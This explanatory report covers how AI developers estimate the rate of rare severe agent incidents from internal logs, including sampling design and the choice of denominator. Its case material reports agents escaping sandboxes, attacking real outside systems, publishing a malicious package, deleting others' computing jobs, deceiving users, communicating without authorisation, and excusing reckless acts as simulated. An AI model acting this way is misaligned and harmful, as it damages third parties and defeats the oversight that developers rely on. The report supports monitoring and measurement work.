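# Estimating how often AI agents cause rare, severe incidents from a developer's internal usage logs

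## What internal logs record and why rare incidents are hard to count

An AI developer's internal usage logs record what its own models do inside the company. Many of the entries come from agents, which are AI models that work in a loop, using tools to act on computer systems. An agent reads a file, runs a command, and uses the result to choose the next step, sometimes for hours without a person involved. Nearly every run ends harmlessly, but in a very few, the agent does something that meets a stated threshold of harm or flagrant disobedience, such as deleting someone else's data, breaking out of the environment built to contain it, or doing what its user plainly forbade. Such an action is called a severe incident.

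Developers have to use their internal logs to estimate how often AI agents cause severe incidents. They can't simply count the incidents, because the incidents are so rare and the logs are so large and incomplete.

### What a transcript contains

The basic unit of a log is the transcript, the stored record of one agent run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, any standing instructions, and the configuration of the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and feeds results back to it. The execution is a loop. At each step the model writes some text, often with reasoning, and usually calls a tool such as a command line or a file editor, then uses the result or error message in the next step. Some runs stop after a few calls, while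 others go on for thousands of steps and start sub-agents, which take over part of the work. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, its grade.

For safety, the execution matters most, because the outcome alone can hide what happened. A pass-or-fail score gives the same result for a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent's reasoning often reveals its intentions before its actions do. But the reasoning can also mislead. After models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, attacked real systems during security tests, the company at first reported that the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later conceded that it should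 not have made such strong claims on that basis alone.

Some agent activity leaves no transcript. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use was not logged by the company. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of the incident from the deletion, and a count based on transcripts would have missed it. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to remove only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

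### Who produces the logs

Employees are only one source of internal logs. They give agents daily work, much of it coding, and can object when something goes wrong. Automated jobs run agents with no person at the keyboard, for instance to generate data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes Claude Opus 4.6 as working in settings "both with and without human operators". Evaluations are tests, some of which deliberately push a model towards bad behaviour. For example, a cybersecurity evaluation may instruct the model to break into a machine, with the model's usual safeguards turned off. Training runs produce transcripts of a model that is still changing as it attempts artificial tasks and learns from its scores. The tasks can also be faulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during a month-long review in spring 2026,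 the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or openings for cheating.

Employees' runs and evaluation runs are different populations, and an incident rate for one may not hold for the other. Suppose employees' runs produce one incident per million and evaluation runs produce 100 per million. A log with a million of each contains about 101 incidents in two million runs, or roughly 50 per million. This pooled rate is far too high for employees' runs and half the true rate for evaluation runs. If the company runs twice as many evaluations the next month, the pooled rate rises even though no model has changed.

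Anthropic has also monitored the populations unequally. It had a monitoring system for employees' coding agents, but it acknowledged that for evaluations it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. It has since widened its monitoring. The four incidents Anthropic confirmed when it scanned about 481 million transcripts all came from cybersecurity evaluations, so they don't show what happens when an employee asks an agent to fix a bug.

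Large numbers of harmless conversations can distort a rate as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models produced some 133 million exchanges in eleven months. Most of the conversations were short. Adding them to a total of agent runs would make the measured incident rate much lower, even if the agents behaved no differently.

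### Why developers want a rate

Developers need these counts partly to decide which models to release, and to whom. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model kept trying where earlier ones had given up. In one internal test it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to confine it, and then posted its results to a public website. Existing evaluations had not captured failures of this kind. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitor (a model or rule that reads transcripts and flags suspect ones), and then restored limited use. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks that followed, but did not give the number of runs. Zero failures in ten million runs would be strong evidence that such failures are rare,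 but zero in a few hundred would be compatible with a rate of one in two hundred.

OpenAI's figures for its coding agents are closer to a rate. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and none reached the highest level. That is at most about 100 moderate alerts per million runs, but many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and the figures omit any incident the monitor failed to recognise.

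Some models are used only inside the company that developed them. For example, Anthropic has no plans to release a system it calls Model 2, which its staff use heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Internal logs are likely to be the main record of real use for such a model.

Developers also publish risk reports, and an incident rate would give outsiders a figure to check. Reviewers already use the absence of incidents as evidence. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

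Anthropic's 2026 ratings of misalignment risk show how a developer judges risk without a measured incident rate. Misalignment here roughly means conduct or reasoning that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, it still called the risk "very low" but judged it higher than before. The report of 14 August, which covers the period to 15 July, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

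Anthropic attributed the change in rating to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web reported that the company also wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The change therefore reflected greater uncertainty rather than a measured incident rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted that "very low" and "low" have any strict definition. Without one, it is hard to see how a measured rate could have justified the change, because there would be no threshold to compare it with. The rating also covers more than frequency. In the breakdown he quotes, risk depends on the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Logs bear most directly on the probability.

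One of the disclosures did include both the number of incidents and the number of runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this happened in ten of 122 runs of one exercise, or about 8%. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so 8% is not a reasonable estimate for an office's ordinary coding sessions.

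### Rates, expected counts and upper bounds

A rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. If the unit is one agent run, a rate *p* of one per million means that each run has a chance of 0.000001 of containing an incident. The expected count is the average number of incidents that *n* runs would produce:

expected count = *n* × *p*

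The actual count scatters around this average. If the runs are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no incident at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). For a true rate of one per million, this gives:

| Runs examined | Expected incidents | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
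| 100,000,000 | 100 | practically certain |

If a model causes about one incident per million runs, a developer who examines 10,000 runs will almost always find none, but the model will cause about 100 incidents over 100 million runs. A model with ten times that incident rate would also show none in 10,000 runs about nine times out of ten, and would cause about 1,000 incidents over 100 million runs.

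The 10,000 clean runs give an upper bound on the incident rate. At 95% confidence, the bound is the highest rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur 5% of the time. For zero incidents in 10,000 runs, it is about 300 per million, so the clean record is compatible with as many as 30,000 incidents in 100 million runs. If a developer calculated many bounds this way, at least 95% of them would be at or above the true rate. People often misread the 95% as the probability that this particular model's rate is below 300 per million.

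Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it. Random scatter in a count is roughly the square root of the expected count, so a developer needs about 100 incidents to get within about 10% of the true rate. That means 100,000 runs if one run in a thousand fails, and 100 million if one in a million does. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) likewise states that the number of labelled runs needed grows inversely with the failure rate. In that work, two thousand runs per model typically showed no failures, so the researchers could not use them to estimate the failure rate. Nor could they tell whether further training had made failures rarer, which is what a developer comparing two versions of a model wants to know.

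Even a very small probability of failure matters if agents are used widely enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously. If a billion users each started ten runs a day, a failure probability of one in a billion per run would produce about ten failures a day.

### The steps from a log to a rate

Estimating the incident rate takes eight steps, and each can go wrong differently. The example below uses invented numbers for a developer whose agents make two million runs in a month.

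1. Define the event, for example "an agent deletes data outside its task without permission". With a vaguer definition, two reviewers will count different things.
2. Choose the exposure: here, the two million runs in which an agent was able to delete shared data. Including runs that had no such access makes the rate look lower than it is.
3. Select transcripts. The developer draws 100,000 at random; a selection that favours some kinds of run will bias the result unless the calculation corrects for it.
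4. Flag the suspect ones. A monitor picks out 300, but it may miss real incidents as well as flag harmless runs.
5. Review the flags. Staff read all 300 and confirm two incidents, though they may wrongly dismiss others.
6. Count. Ten sub-agents that make the same mistake under the same instructions could be one incident or ten.
7. Bound the rate. Two in 100,000 is 20 per million, with an upper bound of about 63 per million, and it is tempting to quote the 20 alone.
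8. Transfer the result to another population, such as outside customers, a step also known as transport. Customers set different tasks under different safeguards, so their rate may differ.

Errors by the monitor and the reviewers compound. If the monitor catches only half of the real incidents and reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of those it catches, the two confirmed incidents imply about five in the sample, and the best estimate for the month rises from 40 incidents to about 107. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes mistakenly dismissed flagged training environments as false alarms, which left faulty ones in use for longer. Missed incidents are harder to correct because nobody reads the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. Kirgis and colleagues argue that for an event as rare and recognisable as a deleted database, people can easily check the flags by hand, and the effort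 should go into missing as few cases as possible.

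## What counts as an incident, and out of how many chances

An incident rate depends on what the developer counts as an incident and what it counts as a chance for one to occur. Anthropic's records of its models attacking outside computer systems give rates from 1 in 23,500 to 1 in 120 million, depending on which runs count as chances and whether four attacks on the same company count as one incident or four.

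### Defining a severe incident

The definition of a severe incident has to be specific enough for two reviewers to agree on whether an agent's actions meet it. For attacks on outsiders, a workable definition is that an agent gains unauthorised access to a real computer system that belongs to someone else, and no user told it to attack that system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported break-ins at three organisations, used a similar test.

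The definition leaves out several kinds of event that a developer may still want to count separately.

An error is a failure at the task itself, such as writing code with a bug. Errors like this don't cross a boundary, and they are so common that counting them as incidents would obscure the severe ones.

In a near miss, the agent gets past a safeguard but does no damage beyond it. In August 2026, Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations and found that models had made use of various misconfigured sandboxes but had not compromised any system outside them.

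Sometimes only luck separates an agent's failed attempt at a harmful action from an incident. One of Anthropic's internal research models scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and tried to break into several, but got into only one. If that one had been better protected, the run would not have counted as an incident, even though the model would have behaved the same way.

In a misuse case, the agent does something harmful that its user wants. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, call this harmful compliance and distinguish it from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. In one of their simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. One run was misuse because the model sent investors a misleading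 figure and then, when asked, removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another run, it sent a misleading notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

The second transcript contains both misuse and disobedience, so a reviewer has to classify individual actions rather than whole transcripts. It also shows a weakness in counting only disobedience. Under a strict rule against ignoring a user's order to stop, warning the investors would count as the violation, even though many people would think it was the best thing the agent did.

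### Severity by consequence and by conduct

A developer can grade severity by consequence (what happened to systems, data or people) or by conduct (what the agent did and what it knew at the time). The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the Anthropic case by consequence, on the grounds that a malfunction of the models directly caused unauthorised access.

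The two approaches can rank the same incidents in opposite orders. Anthropic's incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it also deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live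 database.

In July, Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 attacks as having the most serious impact. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because the model had gone to great lengths to publish the package and had disregarded a lot of evidence that it was on the real internet.

An agent's conduct predicts what the model will do next time better than the consequences do, because consequences also depend on things the agent doesn't control. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and most of the systems that installed it were built to handle malware. If hospitals had installed it, the same conduct would have done far more damage. Consequences are easier to verify, though, and they are what the victims care about.

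Conduct is harder to judge, though, especially when the instructions are loose. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look. The models therefore broke no explicit rule, and a reviewer who counted only flagrant disobedience might find no incidents. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Such an instruction guides the model and gives reviewers a clear rule to check the transcript against.

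Developers can make conduct countable by listing the actions that qualify. In simulated versions of the exercise, Anthropic counted a run if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. This definition includes runs in which an agent deceives someone but never breaks into anything, so it will usually produce a higher count than a definition based on access. Developers can publish both counts if they label each one.

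### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public catalogue that grades severity by conduct. In June 2026 it contained 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on two scales:

- Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended. Examples in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include breaking out of sandboxes, circumventing safeguards and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have.
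- Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. It includes lying to users, erasing evidence, and choosing a method because it is less likely to be caught.

Each scale has four tiers, based on the level of oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from conduct that stays within the bounds of the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 scores each incident within its tier. The overreach score reflects how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing, and the deception score reflects how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents it graded come from its own system card, the document Anthropic published about the model's tests.

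Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No incident involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

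The scales do not measure harm. An agent that wiped a customer database because of a typo would score very low on both, and an agent that cheated on a test with an ingenious exploit could score high without hurting anyone. Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents would probably score low on deception, since the company found no attempt to conceal evidence. The incidents' overreach score would depend on what the models knew, which is disputed.

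METR assembled the catalogue from three kinds of source:

| Source | Incidents | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | The most interesting cases from a quick review of cheating |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for incidents, and METR kept those described in enough detail |
| Companies, anonymously | 2 | Participants in METR's risk assessment shared them |

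The public cases are 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR excluded evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes most of the cases happened during real use. It warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed, or caught but did not report.

The catalogue lists incidents but not the number of runs that produced them, so it doesn't show how often incidents occur. Thirteen of the incidents come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and seven from the card for Opus 4.7. If the first card drew on ten million runs and the second on one million (both invented numbers), the rates would be 1.3 and 7 per million, and Opus 4.7 would have the higher rate despite having fewer incidents in the catalogue.

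Adding the number of runs would not be enough to calculate a rate, because the count of incidents is also incomplete. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and included only the most interesting in the catalogue. This selection also affects percentages. The 25 incidents with both overreach and deception make up 57% of the catalogue, but deceptive cases are more interesting and so more likely to be chosen. A rise in the total would not show that agents were getting worse, because METR adds cases as it finds them, and a more thorough search would also raise the total. The catalogue is better suited to showing that a kind of failure exists, or to checking whether a monitor flags known examples of it.

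### Hard cases

**The agent believes it is in a simulation.** Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated the new evidence as real. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but this does not establish what it believed at the time.

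If the definition required the agent to know its target was real, the count would depend on that dispute. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, so its attacks would count. Whether Mythos 5's attacks count would be arguable. The internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised a real company, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into a third party's machine in January 2026, nearly always treated its targets as part of the exercise. The total could be anywhere from one to four, and it could change without any new event. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' conduct was misaligned. A more stable method is to count unauthorised access, which can be confirmed from logs or by victims, and record the agent's apparent belief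 separately.

The opposite case is an agent that correctly believes it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour towards mock websites or applications on the grounds that they were not real. In one example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Nobody lost any money, so there were no incidents under a definition based on consequences, but there could be 250 per million episodes under one based on conduct. Anthropic considers the behaviour concerning because a model may not be able to tell a simulation from the real thing.

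**The agent does harm by honest mistake.** The agent that deleted other people's computing jobs at Anthropic, apparently thinking they were its own, caused real harm. This counts as an incident under a definition based on consequences if the loss was large enough, but it may not under one based on conduct, because the agent may have done nothing worse than misread a list. Lynch and colleagues try to establish whether a model made an ordinary mistake or understood that it was in conflict with its operator and went ahead anyway.

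Many cases fall between an honest mistake and clear, knowing disobedience. Opus 4.7 usually answered that it was authorised to attack the real company. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted and that it had never checked. The early Opus 4.6 first accidentally knocked its own target offline. It tried eight times over the run to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It also broke into someone else's machine and read a person's private information. Reckless cases like these need their own category, and a count based on consequence should include all of them.

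**One incident can span several runs.** The Opus 4.7 attacks all targeted the same company and came from four runs of one evaluation. Anthropic counts them as one incident, so its total is four incidents in seven runs. Incidents could also be grouped by cause. One partner built all the evaluations involved, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a single problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent failures by models.

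Seven is the count for estimating the chance that a given run goes wrong, and four is the number of separate events for the company to investigate. The single shared cause matters because the usual formulas for rates assume that incidents are independent. Four incidents produced by one misconfigured environment are weaker evidence about other environments than four with unrelated causes would be.

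Incidents are harder to count when agents work together. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Casar (2026), a US Representative who wrote to both companies, OpenAI acknowledged in its report that staff had noticed unauthorised communication between the models in late May. Such an incident may be spread across several transcripts, so counting each transcript would count it more than once, and reading each one in isolation could miss it. It may also be unclear where the incident ends. Casar notes that METR lists "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. A developer can reduce the confusion by setting a rule in advance, for example that runs belong to one incident if they share a target and either the same instructions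 or information passed between agents.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

The simplest unit of exposure is the transcript, but how many transcripts a job produces depends on the software. An agent that handles a job alone leaves one transcript, while one that starts 20 sub-agents, each with its own transcript, leaves 21. If one incident occurs in 1,000 jobs of the second kind, the rate is 1 in 1,000 per job but about 1 in 21,000 per transcript. A new tool that splits work among more sub-agents would lower the rate per transcript without making the agents any safer.

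Counting whole runs avoids this, but treats a two-minute question and a two-day project as equal. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the one involving Mythos 5 contained nearly 1,900 actions. Longer runs give an agent more chances to do harm. If each action carries the same small chance *h* of starting an incident, independently of the others, the chance that a run of *k* actions contains at least one is:

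chance per run = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ ≈ *h* × *k*, when *h* × *k* is small

If *h* is one in ten million, the chance of an incident is about two in a million for a run of 20 actions and about 200 in a million for a run of 2,000. If a company's employees started giving agents longer tasks, its rate per run would therefore rise even with the same rate per action.

A rate per hour also depends on how long the runs last. Three incidents in 141,000 runs would be one per 47,000 hours if the runs averaged an hour, and one per 235,000 hours if they averaged five. Hours are convenient for planning, but they are a poor unit for comparing models that run at different speeds, because a faster model takes more actions per hour.

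The assumption that every action carries equal risk is also doubtful. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company. The internal research model worked on its exercise as intended until the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and only then looked elsewhere. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks. Risk seems to be concentrated when an agent is stuck. Once an attack begins, dozens of harmful actions can follow, so a rate per action should count the start of each incident, not every harmful step.

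This is the argument for measuring exposure by opportunity, meaning a situation in which the incident could realistically occur. For the attacks on outsiders, an opportunity might be a run with an open route to the internet and a task the agent can't complete. The rate per run is then a product:

rate per run = share of runs with an opportunity × rate per opportunity

Suppose one run in 10,000 gives the agent an opportunity to attack an outsider, and it attacks in 8% of those runs. The rate is eight attacks per million runs. If the developer fixes its sandboxes so that only one run in 100,000 presents an opportunity, the rate falls to 0.8 per million, even though the agent still attacks in 8% of them. If the developer instead switches to a new model that attacks in 4% of opportunities, the rate falls to four per million. A developer that tracks only the rate per run can't tell whether opportunities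 became rarer or the agent became less likely to attack when it had one.

Anthropic's training data show how narrowing the denominator can change a rate. The 0.025% rate of misbehaviour excused by a simulation covers all of Mythos 5's training episodes, but the cases were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer. Within certain interactive computer and website tasks, Anthropic put the rate at 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. An engineer trying to fix those tasks needs these higher rates.

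Opportunities for misbehavior, such as impossible tasks or ambiguous permissions, are much harder to count than runs because someone has to identify them in the logs. Anthropic can create these situations artificially and measure how often a model misbehaves in them, but it does not know how often they arise in real use. A rate per opportunity cannot predict how many incidents will occur unless we also know what share of runs present an opportunity. It is most useful for comparing models, while a rate per run is the practical choice for forecasting, as long as future runs resemble past ones.

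### Anthropic's scans of 141,000 and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents involving six runs: four by Opus 4.7, one by Mythos 5 and one by the internal research model. None of the victims Anthropic initially reached had noticed the activity.

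The review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The volume of transcripts was large and Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it had relied on AI agents to search for relevant material. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, and found the fourth incident among them, the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

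The error was in choosing which transcripts to examine, so reading the 141,006 more carefully would not have corrected it. A rate of four incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 35,000, would also be wrong, because the fourth incident came from outside those runs. The denominator would have to include the missed transcripts too.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and logs of sub-agents. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

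The scans support four different rates:

| Exposure | Count | Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 cybersecurity runs | 6 runs | 1 in 23,500 | Chance that a run picked at random from the July review attacked a real outsider |
| 141,006 cybersecurity runs | 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 | Separate incidents per run in the July review |
| 481 million mixed transcripts | 7 runs | 1 in 69 million | Chance that a transcript picked at random from the wider pool records such an attack |
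| 481 million mixed transcripts | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million | Separate incidents per transcript in the wider pool |

The lowest rate is about 5,100 times smaller than the highest, although the models behaved in the same way throughout. Almost all of the difference comes from the denominator. Moving to the wider pool changes the rate by a factor of thousands, whereas counting incidents instead of runs changes it by a factor of about two.

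Using the wrong rate can make a forecast wildly inaccurate. Suppose Anthropic planned another 500,000 cybersecurity runs under the conditions that existed before July. It would expect about 11 incidents at a rate of 1 in 47,000, but only 0.004 at 1 in 120 million, which would give it no reason to change anything. Conversely, if it applied the 1 in 47,000 rate to all 481 million transcripts, it would expect more than 10,000 incidents, whereas the scan found four.

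Using the 9.2 million flagged transcripts as the denominator instead gives one incident in 2.3 million. This isn't a rate per opportunity, because a web address can appear in a transcript even if the agent had no internet access. Many of the 141,006 runs may not have presented a real opportunity either, since Anthropic selected them because a model *could* have had access. The rate among runs that did have an open connection may be much higher than 1 in 23,500.

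The wider scan is most useful as a search for similar attacks elsewhere. Finding none in a large and varied pool is good evidence that they were rare outside the cybersecurity evaluations, though the two stages may have missed some. But the first stage checked only for signs of internet access. An agent that destroyed a colleague's files without going online could have gone unflagged, so 1 in 120 million is not a rate for severe incidents in general. Anthropic also ruled out only cases of similar or worse severity, so milder ones may have occurred.

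It is also unclear what the original 141,006 runs included. In a letter of 2 September, Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered when asked what period, models and types of evaluation they covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The discovery of the fourth incident answered the last question, but the others affect how to interpret the rate. Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of 40 challenges. If the 141,006 runs included many short tests of older, less capable models, the overall rate would understate the rate for newer models on long exercises. For example, if Mythos 5 accounted for only 5,000 of the runs, its single incident would give a rate of 1 in 5,000. That estimate would be very rough, but it would be more relevant to the next powerful model than an average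 over every model since early 2025.

Both scans covered logs from evaluation and training, not from employees' work, so none of the four rates estimates how often an employee's coding agent behaves this way. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Casar had also asked how many times in the past year a model deployed inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, and complained that the company did not address this in its reply. That count would be the numerator of a rate for internal deployment, but calculating the rate would also require the number of runs in which a model could have acted outside its container.

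## Choosing which transcripts to read

A developer has far more transcripts than its staff can read. How it chooses which ones to read determines whether it can use the incidents it finds to estimate how many are in the transcripts it didn't read. The key quantity is the inclusion probability, the chance that the developer selects a given transcript for review.

### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same inclusion probability. If reviewers read *n* transcripts out of *N*, that probability is *n*/*N*, and they estimate the total number of incidents by multiplying the number they find by *N*/*n*.

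Random sampling gives estimates that are right on average, but when incidents are rare, any single estimate is almost always wrong. If a log holds 100 million transcripts and 100 incidents, or one per million, reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts have only about a 1% chance of finding any incidents. They will nearly always estimate zero. When they do find an incident, they multiply it by 10,000 and estimate 10,000 incidents, a hundred times too many. Over many repetitions the estimates average 100, but the developer draws only one sample, and no possible sample gives an estimate near 100. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in checking classifiers for defects, where random sampling is unbiased but has high variance when defects are rare.

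Reading more transcripts helps only at an enormous scale. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated that people would need to read about 75 transcripts, and find no flaws, to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more in a test for agents. This assumes that the readers recognise 80% of the flaws they see. For a rate of one per million, the same calculation gives about 3.75 million transcripts. Even in their much more favourable setting, the transcripts they used to develop their detectors contained few clear flaws, so they planted artificial ones.

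### Stratified sampling and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Stratified sampling divides the log into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. The developer can then read more of the runs where incidents are more likely, such as those where an agent had permission to delete shared data. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends this for any rare but critical category. Its example is mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations.

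Suppose a log of a million transcripts contains 10 incidents. A simple rule marks 20,000 of the transcripts as risky, and these contain nine of the incidents. The other 980,000 contain one. The developer knows the sizes of the two groups but not which transcripts contain incidents. If reviewers read 10,000 transcripts drawn at random from the whole log, they will find 0.1 incidents on average. If they instead read 5,000 drawn at random from each group, they will find about 2.3 on average.

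The raw count of finds is now misleading, because reviewers read one in four of the risky transcripts but only one in 196 of the others. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, corrects for the difference. Each incident that reviewers find counts as 1/*π*, where *π* is the inclusion probability of its transcript:

estimated total = sum of 1/*π* over the incidents found

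An incident among the risky transcripts therefore counts as four, and one among the others counts as 196. The estimate is right on average. An incident with inclusion probability *π* appears in a fraction *π* of samples and adds 1/*π* each time, so its average contribution is one. This works for any inclusion probabilities, as long as the developer knows them and none is zero.

How far the estimate scatters depends on how small the probabilities are. If the developer selects each transcript independently of the others, then:

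variance = sum of (1 − *π*)/*π* over all incidents in the log

The developer hasn't seen all the incidents, so it estimates the variance from those it found by adding up (1 − *π*)/*π*² for each. The standard error is the square root of this sum.

Suppose reviewers find one incident in a stratum sampled at 0.2%. The estimate for the stratum is then 1/0.002, or 500 incidents. The estimated variance is 0.998/0.002², or 249,500, so the standard error is also about 500. The usual range of two standard errors either side would run from about −500 to 1,500, although the count can't be negative. One find is consistent with very different true counts, since a stratum with 50 incidents would produce exactly one find about 9% of the time, and a stratum with 1,500 would do so about 15% of the time.

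If reviewers find no incidents, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, which makes the result look certain. But the true rate could be higher. The rule of three puts its upper bound at three divided by the number of transcripts read, so if reviewers read 2,000 transcripts from a million and find no incidents, the million could still contain up to about 1,500. The developer should report this bound instead of an estimate of zero with no error.

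### Dividing a fixed reading budget

Suppose the developer in the example can afford 10,000 readings. The way it divides them affects both how many incidents it finds and how well it can estimate the true total of 10:

| Risky transcripts read | Other transcripts read | Incidents found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9,800 | 0.1 | 31 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 1.4 | 14 |
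| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 9,800 | 200 | 4.4 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 4.5 | no valid estimate |

The first row samples both groups at the same rate. The second has the smallest standard error, and the developer would need 50,000 readings at a uniform rate to match it. The split comes from a standard rule for rare events, which makes the number of readings in each stratum proportional to

*N* × √*p*

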